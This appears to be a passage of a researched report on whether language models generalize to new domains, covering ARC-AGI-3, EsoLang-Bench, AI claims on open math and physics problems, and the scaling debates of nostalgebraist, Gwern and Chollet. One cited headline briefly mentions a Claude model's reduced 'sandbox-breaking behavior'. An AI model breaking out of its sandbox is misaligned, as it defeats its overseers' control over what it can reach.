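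On a Witness puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move. On a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored lower than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on data from the same genre, but his benchmark can't show what data Anthropic used. One private benchmark is also limited evidence, and a model might recognize common mechanics simply because many published games use them.

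According to Faisal, the team Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 contest with a score of 72.56%, using a system that runs offline. That is higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's score in the Standard harness, but the two scores measure different things because contest entrants can design their software for this kind of game. ARC Prize reports that one entrant found that results on the public games did not reliably predict leaderboard scores.

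ARC Prize has responded by repeatedly changing the test. Faisal reports that it plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas rather than known ones. Results on a new format are most informative about generalization in the first months, before developers have had time to train for it. The first results on ARC-AGI-3 were below 1%, though they might have been higher with a harness that had better memory.

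### Programming in languages that hardly anyone uses

EsoLang-Bench relies on its programming languages being rare, since they are real and can't be kept secret. Sharma and Chopra chose five esoteric languages, invented mainly as jokes or intellectual exercises. All five are Turing-complete, meaning they can in principle carry out any calculation that Python can.

The benchmark has 80 problems, with 20 in each of four difficulty tiers. An easy problem might be to add two whole numbers. A medium one might be to shift each letter in a message by a fixed number of places, and the hardest include finding the longest increasing sequence within a list. A program counts as correct only if it produces exactly the right output on six tests.

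Sharma and Chopra could not inspect the models' training text, so they estimated how rare each language is by counting the public repositories tagged with its name on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. The table gives those counts and the best score any of five models achieved with any prompting method.

| Language | How it works | Repositories | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | A mainstream language | 684,596 | 100% |
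| JavaScript | A mainstream language | 648,084 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | Eight commands change numbers in a row of memory cells | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | Only spaces, tabs and line breaks have any effect | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | Commands lie on a grid and can change the direction of travel | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | Programs apply functions to other functions | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | Programs look like the dialogue of a play | 11 | 2.5% |

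GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, had the best result. It solved nine of the 80 problems (11.2%), and all nine were easy. The other models were OpenAI's o4-mini, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The prompt included full documentation for the language, so the models did not have to rely on their training for its rules.

Including three solved programs in the prompt hardly helped. Sharma and Chopra state that it raised accuracy by an average of 0.8 percentage points, but the individual scores they list imply only about 0.3. Giving the models eight attempts at each problem also helped little. The most useful method was to run the model's program, show it the errors and let it try again, up to five times. This raised GPT-5.4's score in Befunge-98 from 2.5% to 11.2%.

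Examples had helped GPT-4 far more with addition in base 9, where it could reuse most of what it knew. Three short programs in an unfamiliar language are much less help in writing a different program. Sharma and Chopra cite Wang, Amjith and colleagues (2025), who tested languages derived from Python and found that examples raised accuracy in one of them from 16.7% to 30.8%. This suggests that examples help more when a model can connect them to something familiar.

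The kinds of mistakes also varied by language. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, only 15–20% of GPT-5.4's programs broke the rules of the language. Many of the others ran but produced the wrong output, often because the model recognized the right algorithm but translated it badly. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, 70–100% of attempts failed before the program could start. In Whitespace, the model often wrote visible characters, although according to the documentation in its prompt, only invisible ones count.

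Sharma and Chopra attribute the gap between 100% and 11.2% to leaving the training distribution, but the change of language also made the problems harder. Python can add two numbers with a plus sign. Brainfuck can only raise or lower a number by one, so even addition requires a loop, and a program that reads ordinary decimal numbers has to convert them digit by digit. An experienced Python programmer with the documentation would need much longer to solve the same problem in Brainfuck and would probably make more mistakes. Sharma and Chopra raise this objection themselves and describe the languages as hard by design.

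The results suggest that something besides rarity affects how well the models do. Brainfuck has about 24 times as many repositories as Befunge-98, but the models did better in Befunge-98, which has a command for addition. Shakespeare has the fewest repositories, but the models solved two problems in it and none in Whitespace. The repository counts are only a rough guide to the training text, and two solved problems are too few to support a firm conclusion. A comparison between two languages that are equally hard to use but differ in rarity would be better evidence of rarity's effect, like McCoy and colleagues' comparison between common and rare linear functions.

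Developers may also eventually train models for the benchmark, although its makers argue that there is no economic reason to train on languages with no practical use. A good score has commercial value once a benchmark is well known. *ARC Prize 2025* notes that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all reported their ARC-AGI scores in 2025, though ARC puzzles have no practical use either. Developers could also generate practice problems easily, because a computer can check automatically whether a program works.

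GPT-5.4 scored 0.26% on ARC-AGI-3 in the month it was released, so its results in Befunge-98 are weak evidence of what GPT-6.2 Astra or Fable 5.2 could do. The model also had at most five attempts. An agent with more time and a computer could write a Python program that translates simple instructions into Brainfuck, test it and reuse it for every problem. This would be a sensible solution and arguably a better sign of general ability than writing Brainfuck by hand.

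### Problems that nobody has solved

A correct solution to an open mathematical problem can't be a copy of one in the training text, unless the text contained a solution that mathematicians had overlooked. Mathematicians can also check a proof without knowing how the model found it or what its training data contained. Solving an open problem is therefore better evidence of originality than getting a three-digit sum right. Failing to solve one is weak evidence against originality, since the best human mathematicians have failed too.

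Many tests use problems from the hundreds posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Sharma and Chopra cite a study by Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), who used Google's Gemini on 700 conjectures listed as open in a public database and addressed 13 of them. For five, the system autonomously found solutions that seemed to be new. For the other eight, it found solutions that had already been published.

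So a problem that a database lists as open can still have a solution in the training text. If the researchers had not searched the literature, they might have counted 13 original solutions instead of five. Even the five were only "seemingly novel", because a search can miss an old paper that uses different terms. Five successes in 700 is only 0.7%, but nobody would expect a mathematician to solve a large share of such a list.

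The researchers started from a fixed list, so it was clear how many problems the system had failed to solve. A company that announces its model has solved a famous problem may not disclose how many other problems the model attempted, how much computing power it used or how much help people gave it.

The most striking claims come from outside such studies. OpenAI states that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture. According to the conjecture, any network of points and lines in which no single line holds two parts together has a collection of closed loops that passes along every line exactly twice. Faisal reports that ARC Prize has also pointed to a proof by OpenAI about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of liquids and gases, and to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Levent Alpöge working with Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed that hypothesis, which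 concerns the distribution of prime numbers, in 1859. A news report of a proof is not a substitute for a detailed check by specialists. Even a valid proof would not show how much of the work Claude did and how much Alpöge did.

A physics calculation shows more clearly what a model might get from its training text. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems about black holes. Physicists had known since 1983 that black holes form abruptly as certain large theoretical universes heat up. In 2003, a calculation for very small universes was too laborious to finish. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 completed it, largely on its own, and found that black holes form abruptly there too.

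If that is right, nobody had written down the answer. But the original problem, the theory behind it and probably much of the method were in print. Fable 5.2 would have extended a known line of work further than people had, which is very useful but does not involve a new domain in this report's sense. A proof that needed a method unlike anything in the literature would be stronger evidence of broad generalization, but much harder to identify, because someone would have to show that no earlier work contained the method.

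Open problems and ARC-AGI-3 therefore test almost opposite kinds of novelty. An open problem belongs to a field with centuries of written methods, and solving it may take a very long argument. An ARC-AGI-3 game has rules that most people can discover in a few minutes, but no text describes them. GPT-5.6 Sol was apparently good at one and poor at the other. OpenAI credited it with solving a long-standing conjecture and was puzzled that it scored 7.8% on a set of simple games.

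### Does one result predict another?

Researchers often judge how well a model generalizes by testing it on one out-of-distribution dataset. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues, 2025) examines whether good performance on one such dataset goes along with good performance on others.

The researchers used natural language inference, the task of judging how one statement relates to another. For example, "A man is playing a guitar" implies "A man is making music". They fine-tuned models of up to 32 billion parameters from two families, Meta's OPT and Ai2's OLMo 2, on small samples from one dataset. They then tested the models on seven other datasets, whose creators had written or chosen the sentences in different ways. "Out of distribution" here means different from the fine-tuning data, because the researchers could not establish whether the pretraining data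 included the test sets.

Which model appears to generalize better can depend on the test. After fine-tuning on a dataset called SNLI, the largest OPT model scored 96.1% on new SNLI questions and the largest OLMo 2 model scored 98.0%. On SciTail, which is based on science questions, OPT did better, scoring 76.8% to OLMo 2's 60.7%. On PAWS, which uses sentences with similar words but possibly different meanings, OLMo 2 did better, scoring 69.6%, while OPT's 49.7% was no better than guessing.

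Two test scores can rise together simply because the model is getting better at the task as a whole. Boglioni and colleagues therefore measured each model repeatedly during fine-tuning and removed the part of each score that its performance on familiar data could predict:

e = actual score on the new dataset − score predicted from familiar data

Suppose a model at one stage of training gets 85% on familiar questions, and models with that score usually get 60% on dataset A. If this one gets 66%, e is +6 for dataset A. The researchers calculated e for every dataset at each stage, then measured the correlation between the values for each pair of datasets. A positive correlation means that when a model does unexpectedly well on one dataset, it tends to do so on the other.

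Boglioni and colleagues found no consistent pattern. Some pairs had strong positive correlations in one model and negative correlations in another. The correlations did not get stronger as models grew, and the choice of fine-tuning data made no clear difference. The researchers conclude that a fair evaluation of generalization needs several test sets.

The study's method deliberately removes the effect of general ability, so the finding does not mean that out-of-distribution scores are unrelated. In the raw scores, the largest models usually did best on most datasets, and it is reasonable to expect a strong model to do better than a weak one on a new dataset too. The study also followed models during fine-tuning on a single language task, rather than comparing finished models on tasks as different as games, programming and mathematics.

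The ARC-AGI results show a similar problem on a larger scale. Alberto notes in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that GPT-5.6 Sol scored over 90% on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 but only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The three tests have the same makers and purpose, and all use unfamiliar rules. But high scores on the static puzzles of the first two did not predict a high score on the games of the third, partly because the games require exploration and partly because the harness removed the model's memory of its own reasoning. The first two scores alone would have led a reader to expect too much of Sol under those conditions, while the third alone would have understated what it could do with its memory intact.

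## How have researchers judged the question?

Within days of the GPT-3 paper's release in May 2020, researchers and bloggers began arguing about what kind of ability could have produced the model's arithmetic scores, which hardly anyone disputed. Later they argued about what words such as "general" and "new" should mean.

### An early critic

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, who has professional experience in machine learning, wrote one of the first detailed criticisms, "GPT-3: a disappointing paper". He was an enthusiastic user of GPT-2, and he criticized the experiments more than the model. He wrote that the arithmetic tests rested on too little theory to be interpreted.

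He saw two ways GPT-3 could be working out its sums, assuming it really was. It might have learned ordinary arithmetic from the numbers in its training text, or it might have developed a generic ability to work out abstract rules, with arithmetic as one case among many. A model with the generic ability could also learn "fake arithmetics", in which the plus sign means something else.

He argued that worked examples should matter only if the model had the generic ability. A model that can already do ordinary addition doesn't need examples to establish that "+" has its usual meaning. He also could not see what the 50th solved problem added to the first 49, since by then the only rules left to exclude would be perverse ones, such as ordinary addition in which 52 means 37. He doubted that GPT-3 had the generic ability, which he thought would be remarkable in a language model. His best guess was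 that OpenAI's researchers had something else in mind: the model learns to add from its training text, and the prompt signals that it should do so now. Later researchers called this task recognition.

Later evidence fits that guess, but it also shows that examples can matter a great deal to a model with no generic ability. Given two solved sums, GPT-J went from almost always getting additions wrong to usually getting them right. In GPT-3's results on two-digit sums, one example brought accuracy close to 100%, so the other 49 could add almost nothing. On three-digit sums, those 49 still raised accuracy by about 15 points, though nobody knows what they contributed.

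### The replies on arithmetic

The post drew long replies on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with people who worry about advanced AI. A commenter called dmtea thought the generic explanation was entirely correct and called GPT-3 the first "proto-AGI", an early form of artificial general intelligence. Another thought the explanation was almost certain because accuracy rose so much between zero-shot and few-shot prompts while the weights stayed the same. That commenter raised their estimate of the chance that existing techniques would scale to superintelligence from under 30% to over 60%. The GPT-J result weakens this inference, since accuracy can also rise a lot when a model recognizes a task it has already learned.

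A commenter called dxu had a better argument. Dxu pointed out that arithmetic looks basic to people, but transformers have no natural affinity for it and small models could hardly do it. Dxu therefore saw its emergence in larger models as strong evidence of generalization, whereas nostalgebraist had treated the late and unreliable arrival of such a simple skill as a reason for doubt. Dxu was right that human ideas of difficulty are a poor guide to what is hard for a transformer, but the jump in performance with size could also reflect a greater capacity to store answers.

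They also disagreed about GPT-3's other scores. Nostalgebraist said he would be more impressed if the paper showed a clear trend toward much better few-shot learning in bigger models. He thought it didn't, because on many tasks the scores had flattened out well below those of fine-tuned models. Dxu answered that flat scores might mean the method had reached its limit, or that the model was still too small for a sudden improvement, as the smaller models had been for arithmetic.

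One of the flat tasks was judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, on which GPT-3 had done no better than chance. Another commenter reported that Matt Brockman had since closed half the gap by writing better prompts, without any fine-tuning. The low score was therefore partly due to the prompt, which makes it harder to infer from a failure that a model lacks an ability. The same problem came up six years later, when GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 turned out to depend heavily on the harness.

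Daniel Kokotajlo, another participant, stressed that GPT-3 confirmed the GPT-2 paper's prediction that larger versions of the same design would become more capable and more general. Nostalgebraist agreed that GPT-3 confirmed a familiar prediction, but he did not agree that few-shot learning was a qualitative change. He compared himself to a dog owner who thinks a study of canine empathy is badly designed but has no doubt that his own dog empathizes with him.

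### A test with fake arithmetic

Asked what would count as evidence, nostalgebraist proposed comparing GPT-3's real arithmetic with its performance on fake ones. If it had the generic ability, he expected three results:

1. Accuracy on fake arithmetic would be roughly comparable to accuracy on real arithmetic, perhaps a bit worse.
2. It would at least be far above random guessing.
3. It would depend more on how simple the made-up rules were than on how closely they resembled real arithmetic.

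One commenter replied that the prompt would have to make clear that the operation was invented, for example by writing it as "@" and giving several solved cases. Another pointed out that many people would fail such a test, which is why IQ tests include similar questions, so failing it would not prove a complete lack of general reasoning.

The 2023 experiments on addition in other number bases come close to this test, although they used GPT-4. In base 9, GPT-4 easily passed the second condition and nearly passed the first when the prompt included examples. It failed the third because, without examples, it did much better in the bases that programmers use than in base 9, even though the rule for carrying is equally simple in every base. These results suggest a mixture of general ability and familiarity that neither of nostalgebraist's two explanations describes alone.

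Nostalgebraist later wrote that his post held up well and that the points he had dropped were relatively unimportant. He admitted that he had mistaken few-shot prompting for a way of studying what models know, and had not realized that OpenAI was serious about it as a practical method.

His later essay *larger language models may disappoint you* makes a broader forecast. It argues that most of the advance had already happened in the smallest of the new models, such as GPT-2-small, and that scaling mainly made their existing strengths more reliable. Future models would be highly useful, but not "smart" in any way that GPT-2 was not. The systems that now master games no one has explained to them are hard to see as less noisy versions of GPT-2. However, they do not cleanly refute the forecast, because it was about larger models, and developers have since added reinforcement learning and long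 written reasoning as well.

### Why Gwern expected real arithmetic

The essayist Gwern Branwen argued the opposite in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). The hypothesis is that intelligence comes from applying simple learning methods to varied experience on a huge scale, without complicated special design. Gwern had expected the benefits of size to be fading by 100 billion parameters, and was surprised that GPT-3 showed no sign of such fading.

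The essay explains how predicting text could produce real arithmetic. A large network contains many possible sub-models, some of which memorize examples while others encode a method. Memorizing is quicker to learn, so it dominates early in training. Gwern estimates that a network could store tens of thousands of solved additions in the space that a general algorithm for addition would take. But web text contains far more arithmetic than that, so a sub-model that memorized all of it would become enormous, and training would eventually favor the simplest sub-model that predicts the text, which "just is arithmetic".

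By this estimate, the 10,000 two-digit additions would take up about as much room in the network as the algorithm, so there would be little pressure to learn the algorithm. The million three-digit additions would take up far more room, which would strongly favor learning it. If Gwern is right, GPT-3 used a method for three-digit sums, which agrees with the result of OpenAI's search for copies.

The argument is weak because it assumes that a model that doesn't memorize must learn arithmetic. The overlapping patterns inside Llama 3 8B are more compact than a table but less general than the school method, and the small transformer that ignored the thousands had learned a simple, exact rule that was not addition. Pressure to compress the data favours the simplest rule that fits it, and how far that rule extends depends on how varied the data is.

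Gwern put great weight on variety in training data. In the video game CoinRun, for example, programs trained on hundreds of levels learned each one separately, while those trained on thousands began to cope with levels they had never seen. Similarly, the small transformers learned to solve unseen formulas once they had trained on 256 others. Gwern also thought that standard language tests missed what was impressive about GPT-3, and suggested that researchers build new ones, possibly along the lines of Chollet's ARC. Although Gwern was enthusiastic about scaling and Chollet was critical of it, they wanted similar kinds of evidence.

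In a follow-up, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Gwern complained that people had quickly come to dismiss GPT-3's results as boringly obvious, since anyone could get better scores by making a model larger. Meanwhile, Google and others were building models such as PaLM on the same principle. The dispute is partly about which result people meant, because researchers had predicted the smooth fall in GPT-3's prediction errors, but nobody had predicted at what size it would start adding three-digit numbers.

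### Weak and strong scaling

Before GPT-4 appeared, a participant in another online discussion of GPT-3 turned the disagreement into two forecasts about addition.

On the "weak scaling" view, larger models get better at interpolating between examples, including rarer ones. GPT-4 would almost always carry correctly in three-digit sums and do notably well on five-digit ones, but would still often miss a carry across several places. On the "strong scaling" view, a large enough model extrapolates beyond its training examples. By GPT-5 at the latest, the model would learn a reliable algorithm for addition, because that would be the best way to predict text containing sums. It would then add 15-digit numbers without difficulty, even if its training text contained no sums with ten or more digits.

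The forecaster thought the weak view was more likely to be right for many kinds of task. On that view, models would still perform very impressively, but they would need vast amounts of data to do so.

GPT-4's record looks roughly like the weak forecast. With step-by-step reasoning in base 10, it solved nearly all two-digit sums but was less reliable on four-digit ones. The strong forecast remains untested, because it concerns a model trained on text without long sums, and no one has published such an experiment with a model of GPT-5's size. A current model's correct 15-digit sum doesn't confirm the forecast, since its training text may have contained thousands of sums that long. Smaller experiments that controlled the length of the training problems count against the strong forecast. Anil and colleagues found that fine-tuning alone did not enable models to solve longer problems, regardless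 of model size, though solved examples with written steps sometimes did.

The philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, use the same two words for different claims. Their weak hypothesis is that a model's error rate falls as a power law of the computing power used to train it:

error = k × compute^(−a)

where k and a are positive constants. If ten times the computing power cuts the error by 20%, a hundred times should cut it by 36%, since 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Anyone can check such a prediction. Their strong hypothesis is that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as the error falls, and they argue that it is unfalsifiable because it does not specify which abilities will appear or when.

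Dxu faulted nostalgebraist for judging GPT-3 in hindsight, without concrete predictions, but the same criticism applies to dxu's reading of the flat scores. The suggestion that a flat score may precede a sudden jump is not a concrete prediction unless it includes the model size by which the jump should have happened. The forecast about 15-digit sums avoids this problem by specifying the ability, the generation of the model and what its training text must lack.

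Rushing and Gomez-Lavin attribute part of the difficulty to a lack of good tests that measure cognitive abilities in algorithms and reflect how those abilities work in real settings. A correct sum may be poor evidence that a language model understands addition, even if it is good evidence that a child does.

### What would robust mathematics look like?

By 2022, GPT-3 could do well on word problems that combine everyday facts with arithmetic when researchers prompted it carefully. In a discussion that year about whether models trained passively on text can learn cause and effect, one participant cited this as evidence that they can learn abstract reasoning. GPT-3 solved the problems from a few examples, without being fine-tuned on them, and was much more robust than the systems of 2018.

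One of the researchers who had started the discussion was not persuaded. He replied that doing well on a certain distribution of problems is very different from doing mathematics robustly. People also make mistakes, but he thought the mistakes neural networks make differ in an important way.

The first participant added that external tools could provide the reliability the model lacked. The other participant objected that the earlier claim had been about GPT-3 without a calculator. He was much more optimistic about models with tools, but thought safety would still depend on how a model reasons internally.

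The first participant had shown that word problems were a task GPT-3 had not been trained for, but not that they were a new domain, since the web is full of them. The reply is testable if "robustly" means that a model stays accurate when the numbers, wording or length change. If it means making the mistakes a person would make, GPT-3's missed carries would count in its favour, and a model could get every answer right without settling the question.

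The DeepMind researchers who proposed the 2022 definition of generalization used few-shot prompting as an analogy. They suggested that the trained model already has the abilities and the right prompt reveals them. The analogy fits better when a model recognizes a task it can already do than when it learns the task from the prompt.

PaLM's performance seemed to jump suddenly on about a quarter of the BIG-bench tasks, which encouraged people who expected abilities to emerge as models grew. *Against LLM Reductionism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that PaLM solved about half the problems in MATH, a collection of competition questions, after Google fine-tuned it on technical text. The essay adds that small transformers have learned fully general algorithms for binary addition and for addition with remainders, and that sudden improvements are hard to explain if models only memorize.

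This is good evidence against the claim that language models only ever memorize, but weaker evidence that they generalize broadly. The technical text contained mathematics similar to the test, and the small transformers were trained directly on the operation they learned. A network that can learn a general algorithm from binary sums may still learn something narrower from web text.

### A survey of language researchers

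Few surveys have asked researchers about anything close to this question. Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, cite one in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, a 2022 review that discusses GPT-3 and PaLM. The survey asked researchers in natural language processing whether they agreed that some model trained only on text, given enough data and computing power, could understand natural language in some nontrivial sense. Of the 480 who answered, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed.

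That is a difference of about ten people, so the survey can't show which view was more common in the field. The question was also about what a future model might do in principle. A researcher could have said yes while thinking that GPT-3 only interpolated. Another could have said no and still accepted that GPT-3 could add numbers it had never seen, because addition may not require understanding language. Still, the even split shows that scepticism about such models was not a fringe position in 2022.

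Mitchell and Krakauer took neither side. They thought large language models might have a kind of understanding unlike that of humans, and that tests designed for people could therefore give misleading results.

### How Chollet changed his mind

In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Chollet described language models as a kind of memory that stores a huge number of small programs, such as patterns for solving a familiar type of problem, and retrieves one that fits the prompt. He said they could generalize locally, but that scaling them up would add skills without adding intelligence. He wanted to see such a model score about 80% on ARC after training only on the basic knowledge that the puzzles assume.

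Six months later, OpenAI's o3 scored over 75%. Chollet called this a surprising and important advance, and wrote that o3 could adapt to new tasks as earlier GPT models could not. He suspected that it searched through possible chains of written reasoning, which would let it assemble a new program for a puzzle instead of retrieving an old one. OpenAI had included public ARC puzzles in o3's training, so the result did not meet the condition he had set in June, but he still accepted it as a breakthrough.

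His concession applied to a new type of system. He still held that models that answer directly, as GPT-3 did, mostly apply what they have stored, and he attributed o3's success to what it did while answering. He also denied that o3 was generally intelligent, because it failed some very easy puzzles. In his view, general intelligence arrives when no one can any longer make tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

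In 2025 Chollet said that systems which adapt while they work were showing real signs of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve problems without a stored method. In 2026 he refused to accept harnesses built for ARC-AGI-3, still applying the principle from his 2019 paper that the developers' own knowledge should not count as the system's. One could plausibly worry that no system can ever pass his test of general intelligence for good, since someone can always try to invent another puzzle. But if ordinary people find each new puzzle easy, it is harder to dismiss the new puzzles as unfairly raising the standard.

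### Poor learners or original mathematicians?

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and co-wrote the GPT-3 paper, told Patel in November 2025 that models generalize dramatically worse than people. He described two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best in the world, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He said that most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and that models are like the first student but with far more practice.

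High scores on difficult tests therefore do not count against Sutskever's claim, because he was asking how much training a model needs to reach them. Evidence against his claim would be a model that learned an unfamiliar skill from about as much experience as a person needs. GPT-6 Astra provided some evidence of such learning in games in 2026. With its maker's memory system, it usually needed fewer actions than a typical successful human player. That comparison leaves out both Astra's training before its first move and the person's years of experience with objects and games.

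Others were more impressed by what models could produce. In August 2025, Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 Pro had proved a new result about gradient descent, which minimizes a function step by step and underlies the training of neural networks. Researchers had shown in a draft paper that the function's values at successive steps trace a convex curve if the step size is at most 1/L, where L limits how quickly the slope can change, and that the curve may not be convex above 1.75/L. Bubeck gave the model the draft, and it proved that the curve is convex for step sizes up to 1.5/L.

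A later version of the draft had already extended the result to the full 1.75/L. Bubeck argued that the model had not copied this version, because the model's proof was different and reached a weaker bound. If so, the proof was original in the sense that nobody had written it down. But it used standard tools to improve a known theorem in a well-studied field, so the model was not working in a new domain. Bubeck worked for the company that made the model, but other mathematicians could check the proof.

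### Disputes about facts and disputes about words

Some of these disagreements are about how models behave, and an experiment could settle them at least in part.

| Disputed fact | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|
| Can a large model add numbers longer than any in its training text? | Retraining it on text without long sums |
| Does few-shot prompting teach new rules? | Invented operations that vary separately in simplicity and familiarity |
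| Is a flat score a limit or a threshold not yet reached? | A prediction, made in advance, of the size at which it will rise |
| Do models learn new skills less efficiently than people? | The same unfamiliar task for both, with a count of the experience each needs |

None of these experiments would settle disagreements about what "broad" means. It can mean that a system does many different things, and GPT-3 and PaLM were broad in that sense. Chollet's sense also requires a system to handle unforeseen situations, which success on a long list of familiar tasks can't establish. Two people who use the word in these different senses can accept every BIG-bench score and still disagree about whether the models are broad.

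"New" is similarly ambiguous. The sum 556 + 497 may be a new string of symbols, but the method of solving it is centuries old. Bubeck's example was a new proof that used familiar methods. An ARC-AGI-3 game has rules that appear in no text, but it draws on ideas a child would know. People who say that language models produce nothing new often mean new methods or concepts, while those who disagree often point to new answers.

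Researchers also differ on what counts as part of "the model". In 2022 the question was whether to include a calculator, and in 2026 it was whether to include a memory system. People deciding whether to rely on an AI system for real work should judge it with the tools its users will have, but researchers studying what GPT-3 learned about addition from web text have to judge the network alone.
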